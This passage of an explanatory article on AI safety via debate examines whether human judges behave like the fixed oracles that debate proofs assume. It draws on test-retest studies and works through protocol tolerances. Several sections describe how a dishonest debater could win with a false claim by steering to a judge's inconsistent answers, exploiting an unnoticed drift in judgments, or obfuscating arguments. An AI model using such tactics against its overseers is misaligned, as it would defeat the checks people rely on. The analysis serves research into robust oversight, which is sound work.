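# How consistent are human judgments, and does AI debate need them to be?

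## What does debate theory assume about the human judge?

AI safety via debate, or debate, is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then argue in turns. A human judge reads the argument and picks a winner, which training then rewards. The judge may be unable to answer the original question, but proponents hope that the argument will narrow to a question the judge can answer, and that honesty will be the winning strategy.

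Since 2018, computer scientists have proved that the honest debater wins under stated conditions. They usually model the human judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In a looser version, the answer to a given question is random, but its probability never changes. The proofs assume that people judge this way, but whether they do is an empirical question.

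### How an argument shrinks to one question

The debate game comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge names the winner, having been told, for example, to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

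Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali, and the judge decides based on where that line ends.

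Counting primes is an exact example of the same narrowing. Alice claims that a certain number of primes lie below some enormous number, and she also states how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and about twenty rounds reduce a range of a million numbers to one. The judge adds and subtracts along the way, then checks whether the last number is prime.

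Debates about most questions people care about end in a less clear-cut check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, and the first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version actually running differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to look up which version is running, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the code.

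Debate theory depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### From a function to an oracle

To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a function H that labels a statement 1 for true or 0 for false. H can be any procedure that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Alone, H can solve only problems that are easy to compute. If one AI system can give it a proof to check, H can solve problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two debaters of unlimited computing power, H can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them takes astronomically long. One example is perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves.

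The theorem shows that a suitable judge exists for each such problem, but not that a person is one. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list its gaps, including that judges are "modeled as limited but free of error". Their one experiment also used an idealised judge, a neural network that guessed a handwritten digit from a few visible pixels. The researchers froze the network before the debates began. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same pixels, so the experiment could not have revealed problems caused by an inconsistent judge.

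The oracle entered debate theory with Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They write a question as a string of bits z, of some length l, and define the judge oracle as a function

O : {0,1}^l → {0,1}

so that O(z) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This is the deterministic form. To capture what they call the fuzzy nature of human judgment they add a stochastic oracle, for which each answer O(z) is a random draw with its own set probability of coming out 1. Each draw is independent of the others. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, who build on the same model, spell out a point that is easy to miss: the independence extends to repeats of the same question. Put z to the oracle ten times and you get ten fresh draws, as from a weighted coin. Both forms are fixed oracles, since in neither does the answer,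 or the probability of each answer, ever change.

A researcher might ask an AI system to review studies on caffeine and learning, leaving out any with a clear methodological flaw. Whether a study has such a flaw is a matter of judgment, so it is a question for the oracle. Alice, doing the review, excludes a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this probability, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4, and Bob wins if it isn't.

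In the example, people answer the verifier's queries to the oracle, but a debater predicts what people would say, based on its training on earlier human judgments. The theory gives both access to the same oracle O, so predictions learned from one set of raters have to match the judgments of the raters who later decide the dispute.

Debate theory treats human judgment as a black box because nobody has the code for it. In classical results on checking the work of a powerful but untrusted computer, the checker relies on having the exact code of the procedure under test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the classical theorems about a single untrusted prover fail once the computation may consult a black box. Setting two provers against each other makes efficient checking possible again.

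Later work still treats the human judge as a black box but changes the rules of the game, largely because of a problem called "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even though both know there is one. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's sub-claims, Alice says where his estimates are wrong, and in the last round his estimate is compared with the human's answer.

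The newest protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), requires Alice to split her claim into sub-claims so that small errors in them don't change the conclusion. This is called a stable decomposition. Suppose the claim is that most published papers support some statistical assumption, and Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on her supporting list. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false item by picking from that list at random. If she had instead said that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and she would lose immediately under the rules because her argument was unstable. The debate repeats this splitting for a set number of levels, and then a human judges the one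 remaining sub-claim.

Li and colleagues state that all earlier theoretical work on debate, like their own, models human judgment as a black-box oracle. They also prove that no protocol limited to querying the oracle does substantially better than theirs on the same decomposition.

Over these eight years, theorists have required less and less of the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate that for an input of a million bits, a verifier needs to look at only about twenty bits, however hard the problem. Their verifier is a deterministic program reading a transcript, and they leave open how the count changes when some queries go to human judgment. Debate is attractive because the judge has to check so little, but this also means that the verdict can depend on a single human answer.

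### Completeness and soundness

What the theorems promise comes in two halves. Take a yes-or-no claim, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no.

Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning at or below s, whatever she does. The 2023 paper's definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. With a deterministic oracle, its protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. With a stochastic oracle, its theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5 for computations whose outcome is not too sensitive to small changes in the oracle's probabilities.

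If the honest side wins each debate with probability 3/5, running the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises its chance of winning to about 98%. This calculation requires the runs to be independent of one another, so it relies on the oracle's independence a second time.

The later protocols adjust the guarantees but not what they are about. In prover-estimator debate, soundness holds on average over many questions, which is enough to guide training but does not guarantee that any particular verdict is correct. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, soundness holds for each question. An honest Alice who can find a stable decomposition wins every run. A dishonest Alice may have only a small chance of losing each run, so the debaters repeat the game until a lie is almost certain to be exposed.

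### What "fixed" demands of a person

An oracle that never changes has several distinct properties. A person could have some of them without the others, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

The simplest assumption is that the judge would give the same answer to the same text on another occasion. Completeness in the protocol of Li and colleagues depends on this. Alice wins the last step if her answer matches the oracle's, and she always wins because the judge gives the answer she worked out beforehand. With a stochastic oracle, only the probability of each answer has to stay the same. Researchers measure consistency by test-retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same item twice. A stochastic oracle can fit the theory exactly and still have surprisingly low agreement. For example, a judge who says yes to a question with probability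 3/4, independently each time, agrees with herself on only 62.5% of pairs (9/16 for two yeses plus 1/16 for two noes).

The judge's answer must also not depend on what she was asked before, because O takes only the question as input. This assumption depends on what counts as part of the question. In the 2018 model, the judge function receives the whole debate, every statement in sequence, so a fixed function can still describe a judge who always sides with the last speaker, though she judges poorly. But if a judge is harsher on a debate because the previous one was full of lies, no fixed function of the debate describes her. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence in which things appear. Order effects within the question change verdicts without invalidating the proofs, but those that come from outside it contradict the proofs' premise.

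The probability must also not drift over time. A judge who says yes to a borderline item 75% of the time all day is noisy, but she isn't drifting. If her rate falls from 75% at nine o'clock to 60% at five, a debater who learned her habits from morning verdicts will mispredict her in the afternoon. In the caffeine protocol, an honest Alice could lose the debate this way, because the raters' share would no longer match the probability she stated.

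Independence is the property a single judge is least likely to have. Someone asked the same question ten times in a row will remember her first answer and most likely repeat it, so ten yeses from her carry about as much information as one. High test-retest agreement can therefore be a sign that a judge violates the stochastic model, if the agreement comes from memory. Putting the question to many raters, as in the caffeine example, can avoid this problem. If each rater is drawn at random from a large pool and answers once, the answers are independent draws with a fixed probability, even if no rater would ever change their own answer. The pool has to be steady, but the steadiness of any individual rater matters little. This approach fails if raters confer, or if the pool is so small that the same few people keep answering.

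These properties are all in the formal definition. The theory needs one more as soon as someone uses it on claims in ordinary language: the same meaning in other words should get the same answer. Nothing in the mathematics requires this. A question is a string of bits, a reworded question is a different string, and O may return yes to one and no to the other without contradicting any theorem. But whoever runs the debate wants to know about the claim and has no interest in the string. A framing effect, a change in judgment caused by wording that is meant to say the same thing, would make the verdict depend on who phrased the last question, and the debaters do much of the phrasing. Holland and colleagues stress that even truthful debaters who reach the right verdict keep discretion over which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. (Whether two phrasings ever ask exactly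 the same question is itself open to argument.)

A question's presentation is everything about how it reaches the judge except its meaning, including its wording, order and whatever came before it. An ideal judge would base their answer only on the meaning.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

A judge can have all of these properties and still be wrong. For example, a judge might always accept a study as sound if it appeared in a famous journal, whatever the day, the order or the wording. She is a fixed oracle, so the theorems apply to her in full, but the result is her opinion extended to questions she could never have examined herself.

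The formal models cannot represent this failure because they define the truth of an argument's final sub-claims as whatever the oracle answers. Li and colleagues, for example, define the correct answer to each final sub-claim as the oracle's answer to the matching query. The theorists know this is a gap. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues called human judgment fallible in many ways and asked, without answering, whether debate could survive an oracle that errs on some subset of questions. The prover-estimator paper also leaves systematic human error to future protocols.

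An inconsistent judge can still be quite usable. If a judge gives the right answer 60% of the time and the errors are independent across tries, the majority answer over many tries is very likely to be right.

### Measuring consistency

Experimenters do not observe an oracle's probabilities. They observe answers, usually two per item, and summarise them in one of a few numbers.

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two sets of answers match. If a judge rules on 100 claims in March and again in June, and gives the same ruling on 84 of them, agreement is 84%. The figure is simple but easy to misread, since two sets of answers will match fairly often by luck.

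Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the judge says "true" to half the claims on each occasion, chance alone gives 50% agreement, so 84% agreement gives κ = 0.34/0.50 = 0.68. If she says "true" to 90 of the 100 claims each time, chance gives 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 84% agreement gives κ = 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11.

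When judges give scores instead of yes or no, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. If the variance between claims is 300 and the variance between a judge's repeated scores for one claim is 100, the correlation is 300/400 = 0.75. If the same judge scores claims that are more alike, with a variance of only 100 between them, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though she is just as consistent as before. The intraclass correlation therefore depends on the items as well as the judge, so figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

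None of these numbers reliably distinguishes directionless occasion noise from a systematic shift, and the two matter very differently to debate. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case from one occasion to another. It averages out if it has no particular direction, but a systematic shift does not. Suppose a judge accepts 50 claims out of 100 in March and changes 16 rulings in June. If 8 go from "true" to "false" and 8 go the other way, she still accepts 50. If all 16 go from "true" to "false", she accepts 34 and has become a much stricter judge. Percentage agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.68 in both cases.

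Some versions of the intraclass correlation count a uniform shift in scores as disagreement, and others ignore it. Suppose a judge gives scores of 20, 50 and 80 in the morning and 30, 60 and 90 in the afternoon, so that every score rises by ten points. The first kind of version gives 0.95 and the second gives 1.

If a judge has a 0.6 chance of answering a question correctly and each try is independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. If something about the presentation lowers that chance to 0.4, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more votes makes a wrong majority even more likely. Telling these cases apart requires counting which way the answers changed as well as how many changed.

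## How much inconsistency can the proofs absorb?

Debate protocols differ in how much inconsistency they can tolerate from a judge. In the simplest one, a single unusual answer can make the wrong side win. In another, the judge may answer every question at random, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. The newest protocols only accept arguments that don't depend on any one sub-claim, but their proofs again assume a judge whose answers never vary.

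### One step, one answer

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their protocols "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to do the task once, and the judge needs far less than that. Their shortest protocol is for a judge who never varies. Alice writes out the whole computation, including the answer she expects from the judge wherever the task calls for human judgment. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks at that step and the earlier steps it depends on, then decides whether the step is right. Alice wins if it is, and otherwise Bob wins.

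In this technique, called cross-examination, anyone in the debate can question fresh copies of a debater that have not seen what came before. The judge never reads the rest of the transcript. A human rater reads only a few sentences of a legal contract, however long it is. The honest side always wins. If Alice's conclusion is true, every step she wrote is right and Bob has no error to point to. If it is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself.

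The result of a debate depends on one human answer. Suppose a contract review involves 1,000 judgment calls. On 999 of them the judge's answer never varies, but the last is so close that she says yes half the time. Her test-retest agreement over the whole list is 99.95%. An honest Alice still has to write yes or no for the last call. Bob chooses which step to challenge, so he picks that one and wins half the debates. Completeness falls from 1 to 1/2, but the definition requires more than 1/2. A dishonest Alice can also exploit the doubtful call by telling her only lie there, if the conclusion depends on it.

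The protocol is therefore only as reliable as the judge's least consistent answer to any question the debaters can find. Suppose she departs from her usual answer at most 10% of the time on any question, and let "true" mean true by her usual answers. The honest side then wins at least 90% of debates, and if the departures are independent, the majority of five debates is right about 99% of the time. As the rate of departure approaches 50%, the number of debates needed for the same reliability grows without limit. At 50% she has no usual answer, so "true" is no longer defined.

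More recent theory still assumes an error-free check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write down the value of every gate (elementary logical operation) in a circuit, and Bob then points to one gate. The verifier reads the gate's address, its output bit and its two input bits. Misreading the address would not hurt an honest Alice, because all her gates are right, but it could make the verifier miss a liar's only false gate.

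### A judge who may be uncertain

A coin-toss question is a problem for the deterministic protocol because Alice must commit to yes or no. In the stochastic protocol of the 2023 paper, she states a probability instead. She claims overall that the computation, run with the real judge, outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and the debaters then go through it one step at a time.

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as 1, given the steps before it. If the step calls for human judgment, this is her prediction of how often people say yes.
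2. The debaters produce a random number together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If Alice supplies 0.7 and Bob 0.6, the result is 0.3. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't steer the result.
3. Alice records a 1 if the result is no larger than her stated probability. If she stated 3/4, a result of 0.3 gives a 1.
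4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the probability.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded bit is the verdict, and no human answers any question. If he stops it at a human judgment, the judge answers only that question, r times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is within 1/(4d) of her stated probability, and otherwise Bob wins. Both r and d depend on how sensitive the computation is.

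This protocol tolerates any amount of random variation in human judgments, which it models as a stochastic oracle. If half of all people would call a study flawed, Alice says 1/2 and an objection won't succeed against her. But an objection can succeed if the probability differs from the one she learned.

### How sensitive the computation may be

Small errors in many probabilities can add up. If a computation has T steps, an error of about 1/T at each of them may change the outcome completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to computations that are K-Lipschitz. For such a computation, replacing the judge oracle O by another oracle O′ changes the chance of ending in yes by at most K times the largest difference between the two oracles on any single question:

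|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| ≤ K × (largest change in any answer's probability)

A computation that asks one question and returns the answer has K = 1. If it asks 100 separate questions and requires a yes to all of them, K can be as high as 100. Lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.9% then reduces the chance of 100 yeses to about 90%. K is lower for majority votes. For the majority of 101 separate questions, it is about 8 if each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, and about 2 if each has a 90% chance. The same computation is therefore less sensitive when the judge is decisive on each question.

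Every computation is K-Lipschitz for some K roughly proportional to its number of steps, T, so the condition doesn't rule out any computation. But the number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K², so it saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. For a computation of 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100.

### Twenty million answers to one question

The proof sets d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 d² log 100, where the logarithm is the natural one. With K = 1, d is 150. The stated probability must then match the share of yes answers to within 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, and the judge must answer the disputed question

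192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million times.

With K = 10 the allowed gap shrinks to 1/6,000 and the number of answers rises to about two billion.

These constants come from a proof that nobody tried to make practical. The 2023 paper also has a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean version has different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers to trust those if unsure. The proof has plenty of slack. The guarantee for a true claim starts at 2/3, loses 1/150 to errors in the probabilities and then about 2% twice to unlucky samples, which leaves 0.63, reported as 3/5. For a false claim, 1/3 rises to exactly 2/5 by similar steps. With d = 15, the same argument gives 0.576 for true claims and 0.46 for false ones, which still satisfies the definition. The allowed gap widens to 1/60, and the number of answers falls to about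 200,000.

This is still far more than any panel of raters would supply. Keeping the gap of 1/600 and using fewer people doesn't work either. In the caffeine example, with a true rate of 3/4 and 100 raters, an honest Alice says 3/4 and wins only if exactly 75 of the 100 call the study flawed, which happens about 9% of the time. A real debate would need a much wider gap, which would give a dishonest Alice more room to misstate probabilities.

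### Two tolerances

The stochastic protocol responds very differently to a change that the debaters fail to predict and one that they know about.

The proofs can absorb an unpredicted change in human judgments only up to the allowed gap, 1/(4d). With K = 1, a fall from 75% to 70% in the share of raters who call a study flawed is thirty times that gap. An honest Alice who still says 75% is almost certain to lose if Bob disputes the figure.

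A dishonest Alice can use the same change if she has noticed it and Bob hasn't. She says 70%, which is now correct. Bob still believes 75%, so he stops the debate. The raters confirm 70%, and Alice wins with a false claim. An unnoticed change of five points can therefore defeat both completeness and soundness. It could also go unnoticed for a long time, because in the 2023 paper, no humans answer questions after training, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

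If the debaters know about the change, the theorem still applies with the new judge, provided the computation is no more sensitive to the new judge's probabilities than it was to the old one's. The right answer may change, though, because the theory defines it in terms of the judge. Under the K-Lipschitz condition, if the judge's probabilities move by at most δ, the chance that the computation ends in yes moves by at most Kδ. A claim that started at 2/3 therefore stays above 1/2 as long as Kδ is under 1/6.

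If K = 1, a shift of five percentage points (δ = 0.05) lowers the chance of yes from 0.667 to 0.617 at worst, so a yes is still more likely than not. If K = 10, the same shift can lower it by 0.5, to about 0.17, which is below 1/3, the threshold under which the theorem treats a claim as false. The protocol would then reward Bob for arguing against a claim that counted as true before the shift, even though the proofs still hold.

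| | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between prediction and judge, 1/(4d) | 0.17 points | 0.017 points |
| Answers to the disputed question, r | about 20 million | about 2 billion |
| Largest predicted shift that keeps a 2/3 claim above 1/2 | 16.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Lowest chance of yes after a predicted shift of 5 points | 0.617 | 0.167 |

The limit of 1/6 applies to the computation alone, and the debate adds small losses. The proof's constants therefore guarantee the honest side better than even odds only while Kδ is under about 0.14 for a true claim and 0.10 for a false one. But these limits are for the worst case, where every answer shifts in the most harmful direction. A majority vote over 101 questions, each with a 90% chance of yes, is still practically certain to come out yes if every chance falls to 85%.

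When K = 1, a debater who keeps up with the judge's changing habits can tolerate shifts about a hundred times larger than a debater who doesn't can.

### Arguments that survive a wrong sub-claim

The later protocols require the argument to withstand some errors. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses if a few wrong sub-claims would overturn her conclusion. They measure this with ρ, the fractional block sensitivity of her argument.

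Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of sub-claims whose errors could overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

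If two thirds of the published papers support a claim and the majority decides, ρ is 4, which matches Bob's one in four chance. If 50 of 99 papers support it, one error is enough to flip the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99.

The debate repeats this at each of d levels, so in one run Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The number of runs needed grows as ρ^d. With five levels it varies enormously:

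| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | ρ | ρ^d for d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 90% in favour | 2.25 | 58 |
| Majority rule, two thirds in favour | 4 | 1,024 |
| Majority rule, 60% in favour | 6 | 7,776 |
| Majority rule, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 312.5 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion |

The last figure is the number of final sub-claims in the whole tree, so debating a strict chain of reasoning saves no work compared with checking everything.

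Prover-estimator debate depends on the same quantity, under the name "stability". An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The 2025 version defined this with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors, with Brown-Cohen and others, of the corrected 2026 version. The new definition limits only each answer's own chance of being wrong, so the errors may occur separately or all at once.

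Alice needs stability only for completeness. If she can support a true claim only with unstable arguments, she loses, but soundness is unaffected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

### Stable arguments still need a fixed judge

Both papers reasonably defend stability because human judgments are imprecise, and an argument that needs dozens of them to be exactly right deserves suspicion. But both proofs use a deterministic oracle whose answer to a final sub-claim counts as the truth, so only the debaters' statements about the sub-claims can be wrong.

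Stability would help if the judge ruled on every sub-claim. Suppose she departs from her usual answer 5% of the time on each, and ρ is 4. With one level of sub-claims, the conclusion would change at most 20% of the time, even if all her slips happened together. With two levels the limit is 80%, and with three there is no guarantee. But debate is designed to spare the judge this work. She rules only on the final sub-claim in each run, so there are no other answers to offset a slip.

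The protocol of Li and colleagues can absorb very little inconsistency. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it takes about 4,700 runs to catch a false claim with 99% probability. If the judge always answers the same way, an honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss exposes a lie. But if the judge departs from her usual answer in one run out of a thousand, an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of getting through all 4,700 runs without a loss.

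Counting Alice's losses over many runs, instead of condemning her for the first one, would help a little. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a lying Alice loses at least about one run in 1,024. An honest Alice may lose as often as the judge slips, because completeness has to hold even against a Bob who steers every run to the question where the judge slips most. Counting losses can therefore separate the two only if the judge slips less often than about 1/ρ^d. This limit falls quickly as the debate gets deeper. For ρ = 4 it is 25% with one level, 6% with two, 1.6% with three and 0.1% with five. The theorems don't cover this version of the protocol.

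If the slips are independent, asking the judge each final question several times and taking the majority answer can correct for them. A judge who slips one time in ten and answers each question fifteen times independently gives the wrong majority answer only about once in 30,000. This requires fifteen times as many human answers, which is small compared with the 4,700 runs. Repetition would not reduce slips that many answers share.

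Prover-estimator debate has a similar weak point in its payoffs. The reward at stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice can win back later whatever a lying Bob took from her earlier. Up to a full point is at stake in the last round, which the human judge decides, but an honest Alice's guaranteed total is only 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 of a point with ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels.

In the proof, the honest Alice always bets that Bob's estimate is too low when a sub-claim is true. If Bob puts the probability at 1 and the judge says no once in a thousand times, Alice loses a thousandth of a point on average, about four times her guaranteed total. The rules let her avoid the bet by declaring Bob's estimate about right, but the completeness proof doesn't use that move. No one has proved whether some honest strategy wins against a judge whose answers vary.

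### Checking a sample

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They instead use a single AI system, the prover, which does the task and convinces a verifier that it did so correctly. Single-prover methods don't work in general for computations that rely on a black-box oracle, so they limit theirs to computations with extra structure, such as robustness. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result.

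The prover lists every question it asked the oracle with the answer it received, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list so that it can't change the list later. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, or 40 if ε is 0.05, and asks the oracle those questions. If more than 5% of the listed answers are false, the chance that the sample misses them all is at most 13.5%, and repeating the procedure lowers it. If 5% or fewer are false, they can't affect the result.

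A conclusion that rests on a two-thirds majority stays the same if just under a sixth of the answers change, so 12 or 13 questions would be enough for it. This robustness condition is closely related to the one in debate. Li and colleagues show that if the questions are fixed in advance, ε-robustness implies that ρ is at most 1/ε. For the two-thirds majority, this bound is 6, but the true value of ρ is 4 because Bob samples only the papers that Alice listed in support.

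Robustness applies directly to a judge who changes her mind. If she accepts 67 of 100 sub-claims in March and reverses 16 rulings by June, she still accepts at least 51, which is a majority. This holds whatever caused the changes, even if all 16 went from yes to no.

The protocol itself tolerates less inconsistency. Chen and colleagues also assume a deterministic oracle, and their verifier rejects the prover if any sampled answer fails to match. If a judge departs from her usual answers 5% of the time, independently, an honest prover passes 40 checks only about 13% of the time. The verifier would usually reject the prover even though the computation would give the same result with or without the judge's departures. A verifier that allowed a few mismatches would need a larger sample, and the computation would have to be robust to the judge's slips and the prover's lies together.

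Chen and colleagues require robustness partly because they consider human judgment error-prone. They argue that a result doesn't mean much if a few changed answers would change it. They suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, could make many ordinary tasks robust, but they leave a formal model of it as an open problem.

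## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Some versions of debate fail if the judge departs from her usual answer once in a thousand questions, while others could still work if she did so once in four. Only test-retest studies can show how often people depart from their usual answers, and there are few of them. Ashton (2000), in *A Review and Analysis of Research on the Test-Retest Reliability of Professional Judgment*, found that most of the work on professionals was in four areas (medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management, and business) and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Such studies are also scarce for annotators, the people who label text for training and testing AI systems. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how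 well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

### Experts who judged the same case again

Fingerprint examiners are a useful comparison for debate because their question has a true answer and they choose from a short list of verdicts. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints again and could declare a match, rule one out, or call the pair inconclusive. They repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changed verdicts became inconclusive, so outright reversals were rare.

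Examiners were very consistent on some pairs of prints and very inconsistent on others, and they were less consistent on pairs they had called difficult. On the retest, they repeated none of their four false matches from the first round, but they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. A second look by the same examiner would therefore have caught false matches better than wrong exclusions.

Estimates on an open scale vary more. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007), seven experienced software professionals spent three months estimating the hours needed for 60 tasks, six of which came up twice. A professional's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. The correlation between first and second estimates was still 0.7, so the professionals mostly kept the tasks in the same order. Whether this matters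 to a debate depends on the question. Someone who estimates 100 hours on one day and 171 on another would answer yes both times to "Will this take more than 50 hours?" but would change their answer to "Will this take more than 130 hours?"

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call variation in one person's judgments of the same case occasion noise. They separate it from lasting differences between people, such as one doctor being more cautious than another. In one of their examples, judges at a wine competition tasted the same wines twice and gave the same score only 18% of the time, usually to the worst wines. In debate theory, only the stochastic oracle allows for occasion noise.

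### Annotators after two weeks

In the most informative test of annotators, Abercrombie and colleagues hired American crowdworkers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then had them label the same texts again two weeks later. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed everything.

Two of the tasks were social. In one, annotators decided whether a text was offensive, and in the other, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two tasks were linguistic. In the entailment task, annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not).

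| Task | Number of labels | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Annotators changed about a quarter of their answers. An earlier hate speech experiment by the same group, with a similar interval, gave almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%. The percentages for different tasks are not quite comparable, because agreement by chance is more common with two labels than with three. If annotators used every label equally often, kappa would be about 0.49 for offensive language and 0.59 for entailment, which reverses their order in the table.

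An annotator who judged the same items twice disagreed with herself on 25.8% of them, and two annotators disagreed on 33.3%. Replacing the judge with someone else therefore adds only 7.5 percentage points of disagreement, much less than the first judge already had.

Suppose a judge oracle has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it with the same probability each time. To agree with herself 74.2% of the time, she must give her usual answer about 85% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.74). She then gives the other answer about 15% of the time, which is within the 25% that a one-level debate with ρ = 4 could tolerate if someone counted losses, but far above the 6% limit for two levels.

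The same average could also come from a very different judge, who always gives the same answer on half the questions and tosses a coin on the rest, and so agrees with herself 75% of the time. An honest debater wins 85% of the single-question debates described earlier with the first judge but only half with the second, because the opponent can steer the debate to a coin-toss question. Abercrombie and colleagues' results are somewhere in between. Agreement varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 11 with 16 annotators per item, so some items were less stable than others.

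The researchers picked contested texts, so their figures probably overstate how often people change their minds about ordinary ones. This matters less for debate, because a dishonest debater also looks for contested questions.

People are not much steadier about their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember facts about their users, participants chose between two answers to questions they had actually asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). That rate shows more consistency than it would if they had only two options, because they could also answer "about the same". Participants in the main study gave that answer 18% of the time, and someone answering at random at those rates would repeat a preference about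 41% of the time.

### Answers from people without opinions

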